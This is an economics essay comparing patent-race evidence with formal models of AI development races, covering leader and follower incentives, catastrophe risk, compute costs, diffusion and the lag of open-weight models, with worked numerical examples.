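Comparisons between fields also miss races in which the follower quit before filing. In 2005, 15.7 per cent of computer patents were in races, compared with 4.9 per cent in biotechnology. Biotechnology may have fewer races, but patents also give stronger protection there, so a firm that expects to lose has more reason to stop. If races began equally often in both fields and no computer firm dropped out, the figures would imply that about 70 per cent of followers in biotechnology quit before filing.

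Win rates are similarly ambiguous. Among the 100 firms with the most patents, wins and losses in close races were slightly more even than coin tosses would produce. Thompson and Kuhn suggest that firms that keep losing either invest more or drop out. The first response would be action-reaction and the second discouragement, but researchers cannot distinguish them using only a list of completed races.

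The evidence on what happens after a race is stronger. When two firms file for a patent on the same invention within six months of each other, small accidents such as a lawyer's illness can decide which is first, so winners and losers should be similar. Winners were 11 per cent more likely to do follow-on research, and did 14 per cent more of it, judging by how often their later patents cited the original one. Losers moved further from the contested invention.

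An early win led to more work by the winner, as increasing dominance would predict. This may be because the patent stops the loser from using the contested invention. The effect was confined to individual projects. Winning one race made no measurable difference to a company's total research spending, because large companies win and lose many races at once.

Other sources miss dropouts to different degrees. A list of disk drive makers leaves out firms that have already closed, although Lerner did control for turnover. The German survey includes entrants that failed, but not firms that had already decided against entering. Internal company records, like those Cockburn and Henderson used, miss fewer dropouts because they still show what a company spent on programmes it abandoned.

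### The race for the human genome

The race between Celera and the public Human Genome Project is a well-known case in which the leader sped up and the follower did not give up. Celera, which started well behind in 1998, broke the whole genome into small fragments and used computers to reassemble them, whereas the public project first worked out where larger pieces belonged. Celera could also use the data that the public project released as it went along. The two sides announced draft sequences together in June 2000.

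Several models could explain this. Celera may have kept going because it had a promising alternative path, because the leader's data helped it, or because it could profit without finishing first. The public project was also not a firm seeking a patent. The case illustrates how these influences can work together, but a single race is not enough to determine which mattered most.

### Prizes, spillovers and what rivals can see

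Followers in some industries could persist because losers still win a smaller prize. A company with the second-best disk drive can still sell it. In Thompson and Kuhn's data, 67 per cent of the firms that lost a patent race still received a patent, usually a narrower one, and losers were as likely as winners to pay the first renewal fee. But German manufacturers also compete in markets with room for more than one seller, and the smaller ones cut their research when new firms threatened to enter, so a reward for second place is not enough to keep followers investing if new entrants may take it.

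Spillovers fit the evidence from drug discovery better, because a company that learns from its rivals' successes has less reason to match every increase in their spending. Such a company may also narrow the gap without working harder, so spillovers could explain some of the catching up in disk drives, where Lerner measured progress rather than effort.

Differences in what firms can see are a less convincing explanation, because followers persisted both in the disk drive industry and in patent races. Igami notes that engineers and managers across the disk drive industry shared a view of where the technology was going, while rivals in a patent race cannot read each other's applications for 18 months. Some followers in patent races may have kept working only because they did not know they had already lost.

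The type of lead explains more of the pattern. In disk drives, firms with old products to protect were slow to replace them, and in Germany, challengers outspent incumbents. Leaders invested more where leadership meant being the largest firm in a market under threat. These comparisons mostly concern market position, so they are more relevant to the replacement and efficiency effects than to stored knowledge. Lerner's study comes closer to testing stored knowledge because it ranks firms by technology, but a trailing firm's faster progress could come from copying the leader as well as from greater effort.

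## What formal models of the AI race assume about leaders and followers

The loser of a patent race goes without the prize but can otherwise carry on as before. Economists who model AI development add the risk that an advanced system causes a disaster that ends every firm's profits, including those of firms that are behind. In an early model from 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had developers decide how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and nobody could change that decision during the race.

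Newer models let firms adjust as they go, or at least penalize them for arriving late. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance side by side until one decides to stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, lets firms slow down and speed up again. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several laboratories that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to research.

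| | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | *Racing to Ruin* | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | None, up to a maximum speed | None, at one fixed speed | None to the laboratory, up to a maximum share of computing power |
| Reward | Continuing profits that depend on both firms' capabilities | The same | A prize for one laboratory and a smaller stake for each |
| Source of disaster risk | The leader's distance beyond a safety threshold | The leader's technology, while anyone is still developing | Every laboratory's research |
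| Can a follower catch up? | Only if the leader slows down | No, because a firm that stops cannot restart | No laboratory starts behind |
| Who works harder? | The follower, or neither | The firm that stops last | Neither |

### Why the follower keeps racing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm's capability does at full speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leader's capability exceeds the level that safety research can make safe.

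The follower adds no danger while it is behind, because the risk depends only on the leader. Research is free and more capability raises the follower's profit, so it always does research at full speed.

In Vickers's race, the follower does less because effort is costly and it has less to gain. This discouragement effect disappears when effort is free, because even a tiny gain then justifies full speed.

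Suppose a year of full-speed progress multiplies a firm's own profit by 2.7 and cuts its rival's to 41 per cent of what it was. Two firms that are equally advanced each earn 10 million a year. If one pulls a year ahead while the other stands still, the leader earns 27 million and the follower 4 million. Another month of progress would raise either firm's profit by 8.7 per cent, which is 2.4 million a year for the leader but only 0.35 million for the follower. If a month's research cost both firms the same amount, it would become too expensive for the follower first. The discouragement effect is therefore missing because of an assumption about costs, not because of anything special about AI.

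The speed limit also stops the follower from sprinting, so the follower can never catch a leader that stays at full speed.

### When the leader waits

The model has two main equilibria. In one, both firms race forever and the gap between them never changes. In the other, which the paper calls pacing, the leader may slow down and let the follower catch up, after which both advance no faster than safety research does.

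To see when the leader waits, keep the same profits and suppose that safety research moves at half of full speed, the discount rate is 0.2, and the hazard rate is 0.1 a year whenever the leader is past the threshold. A leader that is exactly at the threshold, three months of full-speed progress ahead, can expect the following, measured in years of its current profit:

| Leader's choice | Value |
|---|---|
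| Race forever | 5.0 |
| Slow down, if the follower will also slow down once level | 5.4 |
| Slow down until caught, if the follower will never slow down | 4.1 |

The leader gives up its lead only if it expects restraint in return. With a larger lead, it has to wait longer and lose more profit. In this example, the leader will slow down only if its lead is less than about four months. With a six-month lead, slowing down is worth only 4.4 even if the follower will reciprocate, so the leader races forever. Only large leads last, although the follower never gives up.

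The leader's choice also depends on how far it starts from safety. A leader already past the threshold may pause completely, or race a little further before pausing. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing, because by waiting it would lose too much growth and remain exposed to disaster in the meantime.

Which equilibria exist depends on how dangerous the technology is. Slowing to half speed lowers each firm's yearly profit growth by 5 percentage points if both do it, but lowers a leader's by 50 points if it slows down alone. With a hazard rate below 0.05, permanent pacing is therefore impossible in equilibria where strategies depend only on the firms' current positions. Above 0.5, a leader would slow down even against a rival that never did, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between those rates, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect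 of each other.

Pacing counts as action-reaction under the investment test because the follower does more research than the leader. The leader cuts back on research to avoid a disaster, whereas in Doraszelski's model it does so because it can rely on stored knowledge.

### What a hidden model changes

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag, during which a new model is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor risk.

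Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly goes to full speed. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that the rival cannot close, because both have the same top speed. With the numbers above, the firms will keep pacing only if a rival would respond in less than about eight months. After eight months of secret racing, a firm would be four months of full-speed progress ahead.

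In the patent race with an information lag, secrecy gave a follower a small chance of catching up, whereas here it gives either of two tied firms a chance to become the permanent leader.

If the hazard rate is below 0.05, pacing fails however short the lag is, and if it is at least 0.5, pacing can survive any lag. The lag matters only between these values, where the firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by admitting outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

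### How far the race goes before it stops

The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* can stop development permanently but cannot slow it down. Only development creates the danger, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from the technology they already have.

A disaster would destroy everything a firm earns, so the firm compares the hazard rate with the percentage by which further progress would raise its profit. In one example, two firms share a market that grows with technology, and the more advanced firm gets the larger share. Let *b* be the rate at which a firm's progress enlarges the market for it, and let *γ* measure how strongly market shares depend on the gap between the firms. When the firms are level, a little more progress raises a firm's profit at the rate *b* + *γ*/2. If the hazard rate is 0.2·e^(0.4t) at technology level *t*, further progress stops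 paying at

t = (1/0.4) × ln[(b + γ/2)/0.2].

When *b* is 0.3 and shares do not depend on the gap, this gives a level of 1.0 and a hazard rate of 0.3. If *γ* is 1, the level rises to 3.5 and the hazard rate to 0.8. Competition for market share, which the firms cannot both gain, makes them accept a much larger danger.

The firms go no further than 3.5 if each can see immediately when the other stops. At that point, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will too, because further progress is no longer worthwhile even against a rival that has stopped.

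The firms may also stop at different times, particularly when market shares depend strongly on the gap between them. The first to stop then stays behind. Fudenberg and Koh describe a "laggard" as discouraged when shares depend very strongly on the gap, but their formula is for the leader, which already has most of the market and so has little share left to gain. When *γ* is 1, a leader two units ahead has 88 per cent of the market, and a small advance raises its profit at a proportional rate of 0.42, compared with 1.18 for the follower. The leader's gain is still almost five times as large in money. But when research is free and a disaster would destroy everything, the proportional gain is what matters, and the follower's is larger.

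Slow detection makes stopping harder, because a firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices. Suppose a firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate of 0.5 a year and lowers its rival's at 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard rate is 1 a year. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, endless racing is an equilibrium if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. At such a high hazard rate, two firms that trust each other will race to disaster only if detection is very slow.

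When firms distrust each other, however, better monitoring can make restraint harder before it makes it easier. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. Both can still stop together if detection takes more than 2.3 years on average. With faster detection, each prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first and relying on a quick response becomes worthwhile only when the average lag falls below about seven months.

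### A contest over arrival dates

Gan's model covers the period between an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to research. The rest goes to safety research and serving customers, but the laboratories' objective does not include customers' payments, so research is again free to them.

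A laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but is not certain to. Each month's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning. Every laboratory also has a stake of its own, worth a third of the prize, and loses everything if a catastrophe occurs at any laboratory.

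Each laboratory weighs a month's delay as follows:

1. If it alone finishes a month later, its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent. This costs it about 2.5 per cent of its expected payoff, and discounting costs another 0.25 per cent.
2. The delay makes only its own research safer, which is a third of the industry's total. To cover a loss of 2.75 per cent, a month's delay would have to reduce the danger from research by three times as much, or 8.25 per cent a month.
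3. Under a common rule, all three finish a month later and nobody's odds change. Delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the danger by 0.25 per cent a month.

The difference is large:

| | Share of computing power spent on research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, if speed did not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
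| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the first row are assumptions, not predictions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would use half of their computing power for research. Given those figures, the model calculates what a common rule would change. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent.

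How much the contest matters also depends on whether laboratories count the full danger of their own research. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. But if each laboratory already counted that danger, the contest would account for only 39 per cent of the original gap.

Because the laboratories are identical and choose only once, the model cannot show how a leader responds to a follower. In the closest case, only one laboratory adopts the common rule's 0.06 per cent, and it falls far behind. The other two then each have nearly an even chance of the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe. They cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 57 per cent.

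Applying the same payoffs to a laboratory with a year's head start gives a similar result. Finishing a month sooner would raise the leader's expected payoff by about 2.1 per cent and each follower's by 2.3 per cent, before discounting, but the leader would gain more money, as in the examples from the other two models. A charge for research could therefore change whether the leader or the followers work harder.

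Under complete diffusion, where every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. Gan calculates that laboratories would then slow to the pace of the common rule. This result would not hold if they kept some research private or published it late.

### Cutting safety to catch up

A follower already working at full speed may still be able to go faster by cutting safety. None of the three models includes this option, but Fernández Domingos and Han tested it in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the decisions of 338 people who were recruited online and paired as rival companies.

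In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 tokens, worth 2 pounds. Unsafe also paid 1.4 tokens more per round than Safe, whatever the rival did. But at the end, the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

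Under these rules, a follower risks less than a leader by choosing Unsafe, because only a winner can suffer a setback. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 60 per cent, and a winner earns 110 tokens in total. One more Unsafe choice adds 6.7 percentage points to the risk. That means an expected loss of 5.5 tokens for a player with a 75 per cent chance of winning, but only 1.8 for one with a 25 per cent chance, barely more than the extra 1.4 tokens Unsafe earns in the round. A player who chooses Unsafe also gains half a step on a rival who chooses Safe, but nothing on one who chooses Unsafe.

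Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both higher levels. The researchers had predicted that the two higher levels would differ and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The result in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis.

That result is weaker than the title suggests. The effect of being behind depended on what both players had just done, as the paper's main estimates imply:

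| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | +34% |
| Safe | Unsafe | +8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | −16% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −19% |

The 34 per cent increase is only just statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.048), and is not significant when players' first-round choices are excluded (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, which assumes that position has the same effect in every situation, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better than position did. If both players had chosen Safe and one then switched to Unsafe, the other's odds of choosing Unsafe would have risen by about 80 per cent, assuming an average gap between them.

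Any effect of falling behind could be larger than these estimates. Choosing Unsafe moves a player forward faster, so people who like to take risks tend to be ahead, and leaders look more reckless than being ahead makes them. Assigning head starts at random, as Kassab and Xie did in their patent race, would separate the effect of a player's position from the player's taste for risk.

### The same race with language models

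Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and compared 60 records of play from each model with the play of 340 of the human players. In the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17 per cent (GPT-5-nano) and 83 per cent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) of the time. Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 per cent of the time and humans 56 per cent. Most of the models played much more uniformly than the humans, although GPT-5.4-nano's play was also varied.

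Two of the models also played in groups of three to five. With no instruction about character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 per cent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly varied with position, at 84 and 87 per cent. When told to act as a risk-taker, GPT-5-nano showed the reverse pattern, choosing Unsafe 63 per cent of the time as a leader and 50 per cent in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal, like the problem in the human data, arises because players that choose Unsafe more often become leaders.

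They also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model outside the main seven, could follow the game. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out the new position after a move only 22 per cent of the time. A player that loses track of the position cannot respond reliably to being behind. The main seven models did not take this test, so differences in how they played may partly reflect differences in how well they followed the race.

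## Which assumptions fit a race to automate AI research

In the three models of AI races that include disaster risk, a laboratory can do research at no cost up to its maximum speed. Real developers pay heavily for research, earn money from the AI systems they build along the way and learn from their rivals. These differences affect whether a developer that falls behind is likely to give up.

### What research costs

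The main cost of AI research is compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run their models. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note for the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Part of this compute serves customers, so the totals overstate research effort.

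Research would still be almost free if the chips had no other use, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how AI is changing the company's own work, suggests that they have one. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the compute going to experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent, but increased work on other models made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. Since compute has other uses, a follower with little to gain from catching up has a reason to hold back, as in Vickers's race.

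The shape of the cost curve also matters. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes, without estimating it from data, that a laboratory must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. If the price of compute is constant, this is the same as Vickers's cost rule. A little effort is then cheap, which helps keep followers in the race.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, may give their developers a cost advantage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher used 2,400 dollars' worth of agent work a day at list prices, or about 600,000 dollars over 250 working days. A rival would pay those prices for the same work, while OpenAI pays only to run the agents. 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an analysis by the research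 firm SemiAnalysis, mentions gross margins above 85 per cent on sales of this kind. At that margin, the agents would cost OpenAI less than 360 dollars a day. The advantage is smaller when compute is scarce, because OpenAI could have sold the same capacity to customers.

### Whether followers have cut their spending

The July SemiAnalysis report described OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly and ranked Google fifth. Meta was spending heavily to catch up, and SemiAnalysis thought it might pass Google within six months. Google had promised Anthropic up to a million of its own AI chips with no right to take them back, which left it short of compute for its own models. Google has since released Gemini 4, so the ranking is out of date. But SemiAnalysis attributed Google's decline to a shortage of chips, which is different from losing the will to compete.

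Anthropic trailed OpenAI in revenue before overtaking it, but it still seems to have committed to spending less on compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays figures of 517 billion dollars for Anthropic's commitments and 750 billion for OpenAI's. If the leader is the company with higher revenue, then the follower, OpenAI, has committed more, as in action-reaction. However, these commitments are for future compute, some of which will serve customers, so they are weak evidence of which company is doing more research now.

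These examples count against the idea that a follower gives up as soon as it falls behind, but they are also the ones most likely to attract attention. As with patent races, a developer that has stopped trying to reach the frontier tends to disappear from the comparison.

### What a lead is worth

Leading developers can earn revenue before the race ends. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares revenue run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. Anthropic's rose from 9 billion dollars at the end of 2025 to a reported 65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's rose from 13 billion to over 40 billion in the year to August. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost close to 40 billion a year, which its sales could cover. A follower with smaller sales needs investors or another profitable business.

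Followers also earn money. Two of their recent models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, are open-weight, so anyone can download the numbers that determine how they behave. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that both could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had produced Anthropic's revenue. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a common index, at 60 per cent of the price. In the race with a month's head start, the follower kept competing when the second prize was large enough.

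Cloutier and colleagues also describe a fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and destroy the leaders' margins. This could discourage followers too, as identical products do in Aghion and colleagues' step-by-step model.

The first company to build an automated AI researcher may also win a much larger prize. OpenAI aims to build one by March 2028 to advance the field under human supervision. If the first company to do so could then stay ahead of every rival, the race would have a finishing line.

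With the finish this close, the prize for winning could easily outweigh the revenue earned on the way. Suppose the finish is 15 months away, winning is worth 100, and a lead brings in an extra 1 a year until then. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the prize is worth 89 today and the extra income 1.1. Even with only a 2 per cent chance that reaching the finish first would be decisive, the prize would be worth more than the income. In the earlier example, where the prize was thirty years away, the income was more important at the same interest rate.

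A target date does not show that the first company to meet it will win everything. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily. Pursuing the possible prize therefore risks disaster, which gives even the leading company a reason to wait.

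### Whether unfinished work counts

OpenAI's targets resemble the steps of a multi-stage race. The company says it had reached the first by September 2026, with an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Progress towards the next target is more gradual than a race of separate steps implies. In November, OpenAI published a second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes gives its estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help:

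| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so these figures do not measure improvement in the agents alone. Success also depends on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for running and serving models.

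Agents that can do a third of the longer tasks are already useful, though they fall well short of an automated researcher. Unfinished work therefore counts, unlike in Grossman and Shapiro's race, and a leader that has made progress beyond the "intern" stage is still ahead when a follower reaches it.

AI also seems to be speeding up research already. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal records and interviews. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other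 companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

A survey at OpenAI points to a smaller effect. The median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents. Under Gan's assumption, losing that much compute would slow research by about 16 per cent, so by this estimate the agents would speed research up by about 20 per cent. The question was hypothetical, and researchers may misjudge how much the agents help them.

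Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. One such forecast for September implied that the best AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person almost 27 hours. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which would be about 12 minutes.

Research may speed up most when automation is nearly complete. Suppose agents work ten times as fast as people, and people do whatever the agents cannot. Research then goes 1.8 times as fast with half of the work automated and 5.3 times as fast with nine-tenths automated. Automating the last tenth raises the speed to ten times, a larger gain than the first nine-tenths brought. These are increasing returns to knowledge. Early in Doraszelski's race, such returns can make the firm that is ahead invest more.

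Stored knowledge is also of little use in AI research without current work. A better AI model still needs compute to run experiments, so knowledge multiplies the effect of effort. Wang's version of that race makes the same assumption, and in it the leader works harder. The main theoretical case for action-reaction therefore fits AI research poorly.

### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

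Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Its lag then grew by a day each day because its score stayed the same. Lags at release are easier to compare, and they were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo.

Mozilla puts the average gap between open and closed models at about four months based on Epoch AI's data, and estimates 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Raschka's figures for how far open models lagged at release don't show such a steady narrowing.

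The lag alone does not show how hard followers are working, because some of their progress may come from diffusion. Anthropic evidently worries about this, since it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in order to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Diffusion helps a follower keep up, but it may also lead the follower to do less research of its own, much as the prospect of shared data discourages an entrant in Hagiu and Wright's model.

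### How a gap can widen while the lag shrinks

Gan's law of motion combines diffusion with research that speeds up as AI improves. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 over the same period as in Gan's model of racing laboratories, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists. At full speed, the leader's monthly progress is

f = b e^(γt) e^(ρF).

Here *b* is the starting pace, 0.0123, and *t* is the time in months. The term e^(γt) is the growth in research capacity as compute accumulates. With γ equal to 0.058, capacity doubles every year. The term e^(ρF) is the speedup from better models. With ρ equal to 2.30, the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end as at the start.

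The follower's capability is F_B, and its own research follows the same kind of rule. Diffusion adds δ(F − F_B) a month, where δ is 0.106, so it closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month. Gan's follower has far less research capacity than the leader, but the equations can also describe two laboratories with equal compute. If both devote the same share of it to research, the gap between them, G = F − F_B, changes at the rate

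dG/dt = b e^(γt) (e^(ρF) − e^(ρF_B)) − δG.

When the gap is small, the difference in brackets is approximately ρG e^(ρF). Substituting this gives

dG/dt ≈ (ρf − δ)G.

The gap therefore widens once ρf exceeds δ, which happens when the leader's pace passes 0.106/2.30, or about 0.046 a month. Over the 18 months of Gan's scenario, the pace rises from 0.012 to about 0.35. It passes the threshold shortly before month 12, when capability is about 0.28. Until then, diffusion narrows the gap faster than the leader's better model widens it.

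The lag in months behaves differently. For a small gap, it is approximately the gap divided by the leader's pace, or L = G/f. The pace grows at the rate γ + ρf, so the lag changes at the rate

(ρf − δ) − (γ + ρf) = −(δ + γ).

The effect of better models cancels out because the follower gets the same help when it reaches the same capability. The lag keeps shrinking at a rate of 0.164 a month, or about 15 per cent each month. If the follower starts one month behind, the equations give:

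| Month | Leader's capability | Leader's monthly pace | Capability gap | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 30 days |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 11 days |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 4 days |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.091 | 0.008 | 2.5 days |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.349 | 0.017 | 1.5 days |

By the end, the capability gap is about one and a half times its original size, but the follower is only a day and a half behind. Customers choosing between models on the same day would therefore see a wider gap, even though the race to reach the final level first would be much closer.

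Without diffusion, the gap would grow about ninefold, but the lag would still fall to between 10 and 11 days. The lag would fall because the follower reaches each capability level later than the leader, when more compute is available, and so passes through that level faster.

These parameters are illustrative. Gan fitted δ to the AI Futures Project's assumption that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's model, which is close to the estimate in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The strength of diffusion and of the help from better models is much less certain.

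### When the follower changes its effort

The calculation so far holds effort fixed. To let it change, let κ be the follower's research capacity divided by the leader's. For a small gap, the lag then changes at the rate

dL/dt ≈ (1 − κ) − (δ + γ)L.

Suppose both laboratories first devote half their compute to research, and the follower then becomes discouraged and cuts its share to 40 per cent. Under the square-root rule, κ falls from 1 to √0.8, or 0.894. The follower's lag levels off at about 0.106/0.164 = 0.64 months, or nearly 20 days, instead of shrinking towards zero. The capability gap at month 18 is 0.18, about ten times as large as it would have been with equal effort.

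If the follower instead uses more compute for research than the leader, it could catch up by month 18 with less than 2 per cent more throughout. To catch up by month 6, it would need about 20 per cent more, which means raising the share of its compute used for research from 50 to 60 per cent. A leader with equal compute could prevent this by making the same increase.

When rivals are close, the leader's better model gives it little reason to work harder. At a capability gap of 0.017, the better model makes the leader's research only 4 per cent faster for the same compute. At a gap of 0.18, the advantage is about 50 per cent. If the follower cuts back early, the leader can therefore gain a substantial advantage later, even if the two began almost level.

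Unequal compute makes a lead safer in a different way. At the same capability and date, Gan's follower does research at 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. The leader could cut the share of its compute used for research from 50 to about 0.86 per cent without being overtaken. With equal compute, a leader that kept its research share below the follower's would eventually lose its lead.

Compute also determines how quickly a follower can overtake a leader that stops. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, because diffusion fades as the gap closes and the follower is left with only its own slow research. A follower with as much compute as the leader takes 4.4 months, even without diffusion. Raschka's lag of 93 days therefore doesn't mean the best open-weight developer would catch up within 93 days if the leaders stopped.

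If the same equation describes current progress, the fact that open-weight models remain behind suggests that their developers have less research capacity than the leaders or choose to use less of it. The lag alone doesn't show whether these developers are short of compute or discouraged by being behind.

The table lists each assumption with the evidence and the pattern it favours. The last row comes from an illustrative calculation, not from observation.

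| Assumption | Evidence | Pattern it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort is costly | Compute has other uses, and Anthropic spends close to 40 billion dollars a year on compute and infrastructure | Increasing dominance, if the follower has less to gain |
| Followers cut their investment | Meta spent more to catch up, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, but developers that gave up are hard to see | Neither clearly, though the examples count against immediate surrender |
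| Each model earns revenue, even for followers | Leaders earn tens of billions a year, and open-weight models can do many of the same tasks | Followers stay in, but either firm may invest more |
| The winner takes a decisive final prize | OpenAI has a target for March 2028, but nobody knows whether arriving first would be decisive | Increasing dominance, unless fear of disaster makes the leader wait |
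| Unfinished work counts, and knowledge multiplies current effort | Agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and research at Anthropic has sped up | Increasing dominance |
| Followers learn from leaders | The best open-weight model is 93 days behind | A smaller gap, but neither pattern on the investment test |
| Better AI speeds up research between laboratories with equal compute | In Gan's scenario, a small capability gap starts to widen at about month 12 while the lag keeps shrinking | Neither while effort is equal; a small change in effort can decide who leads |
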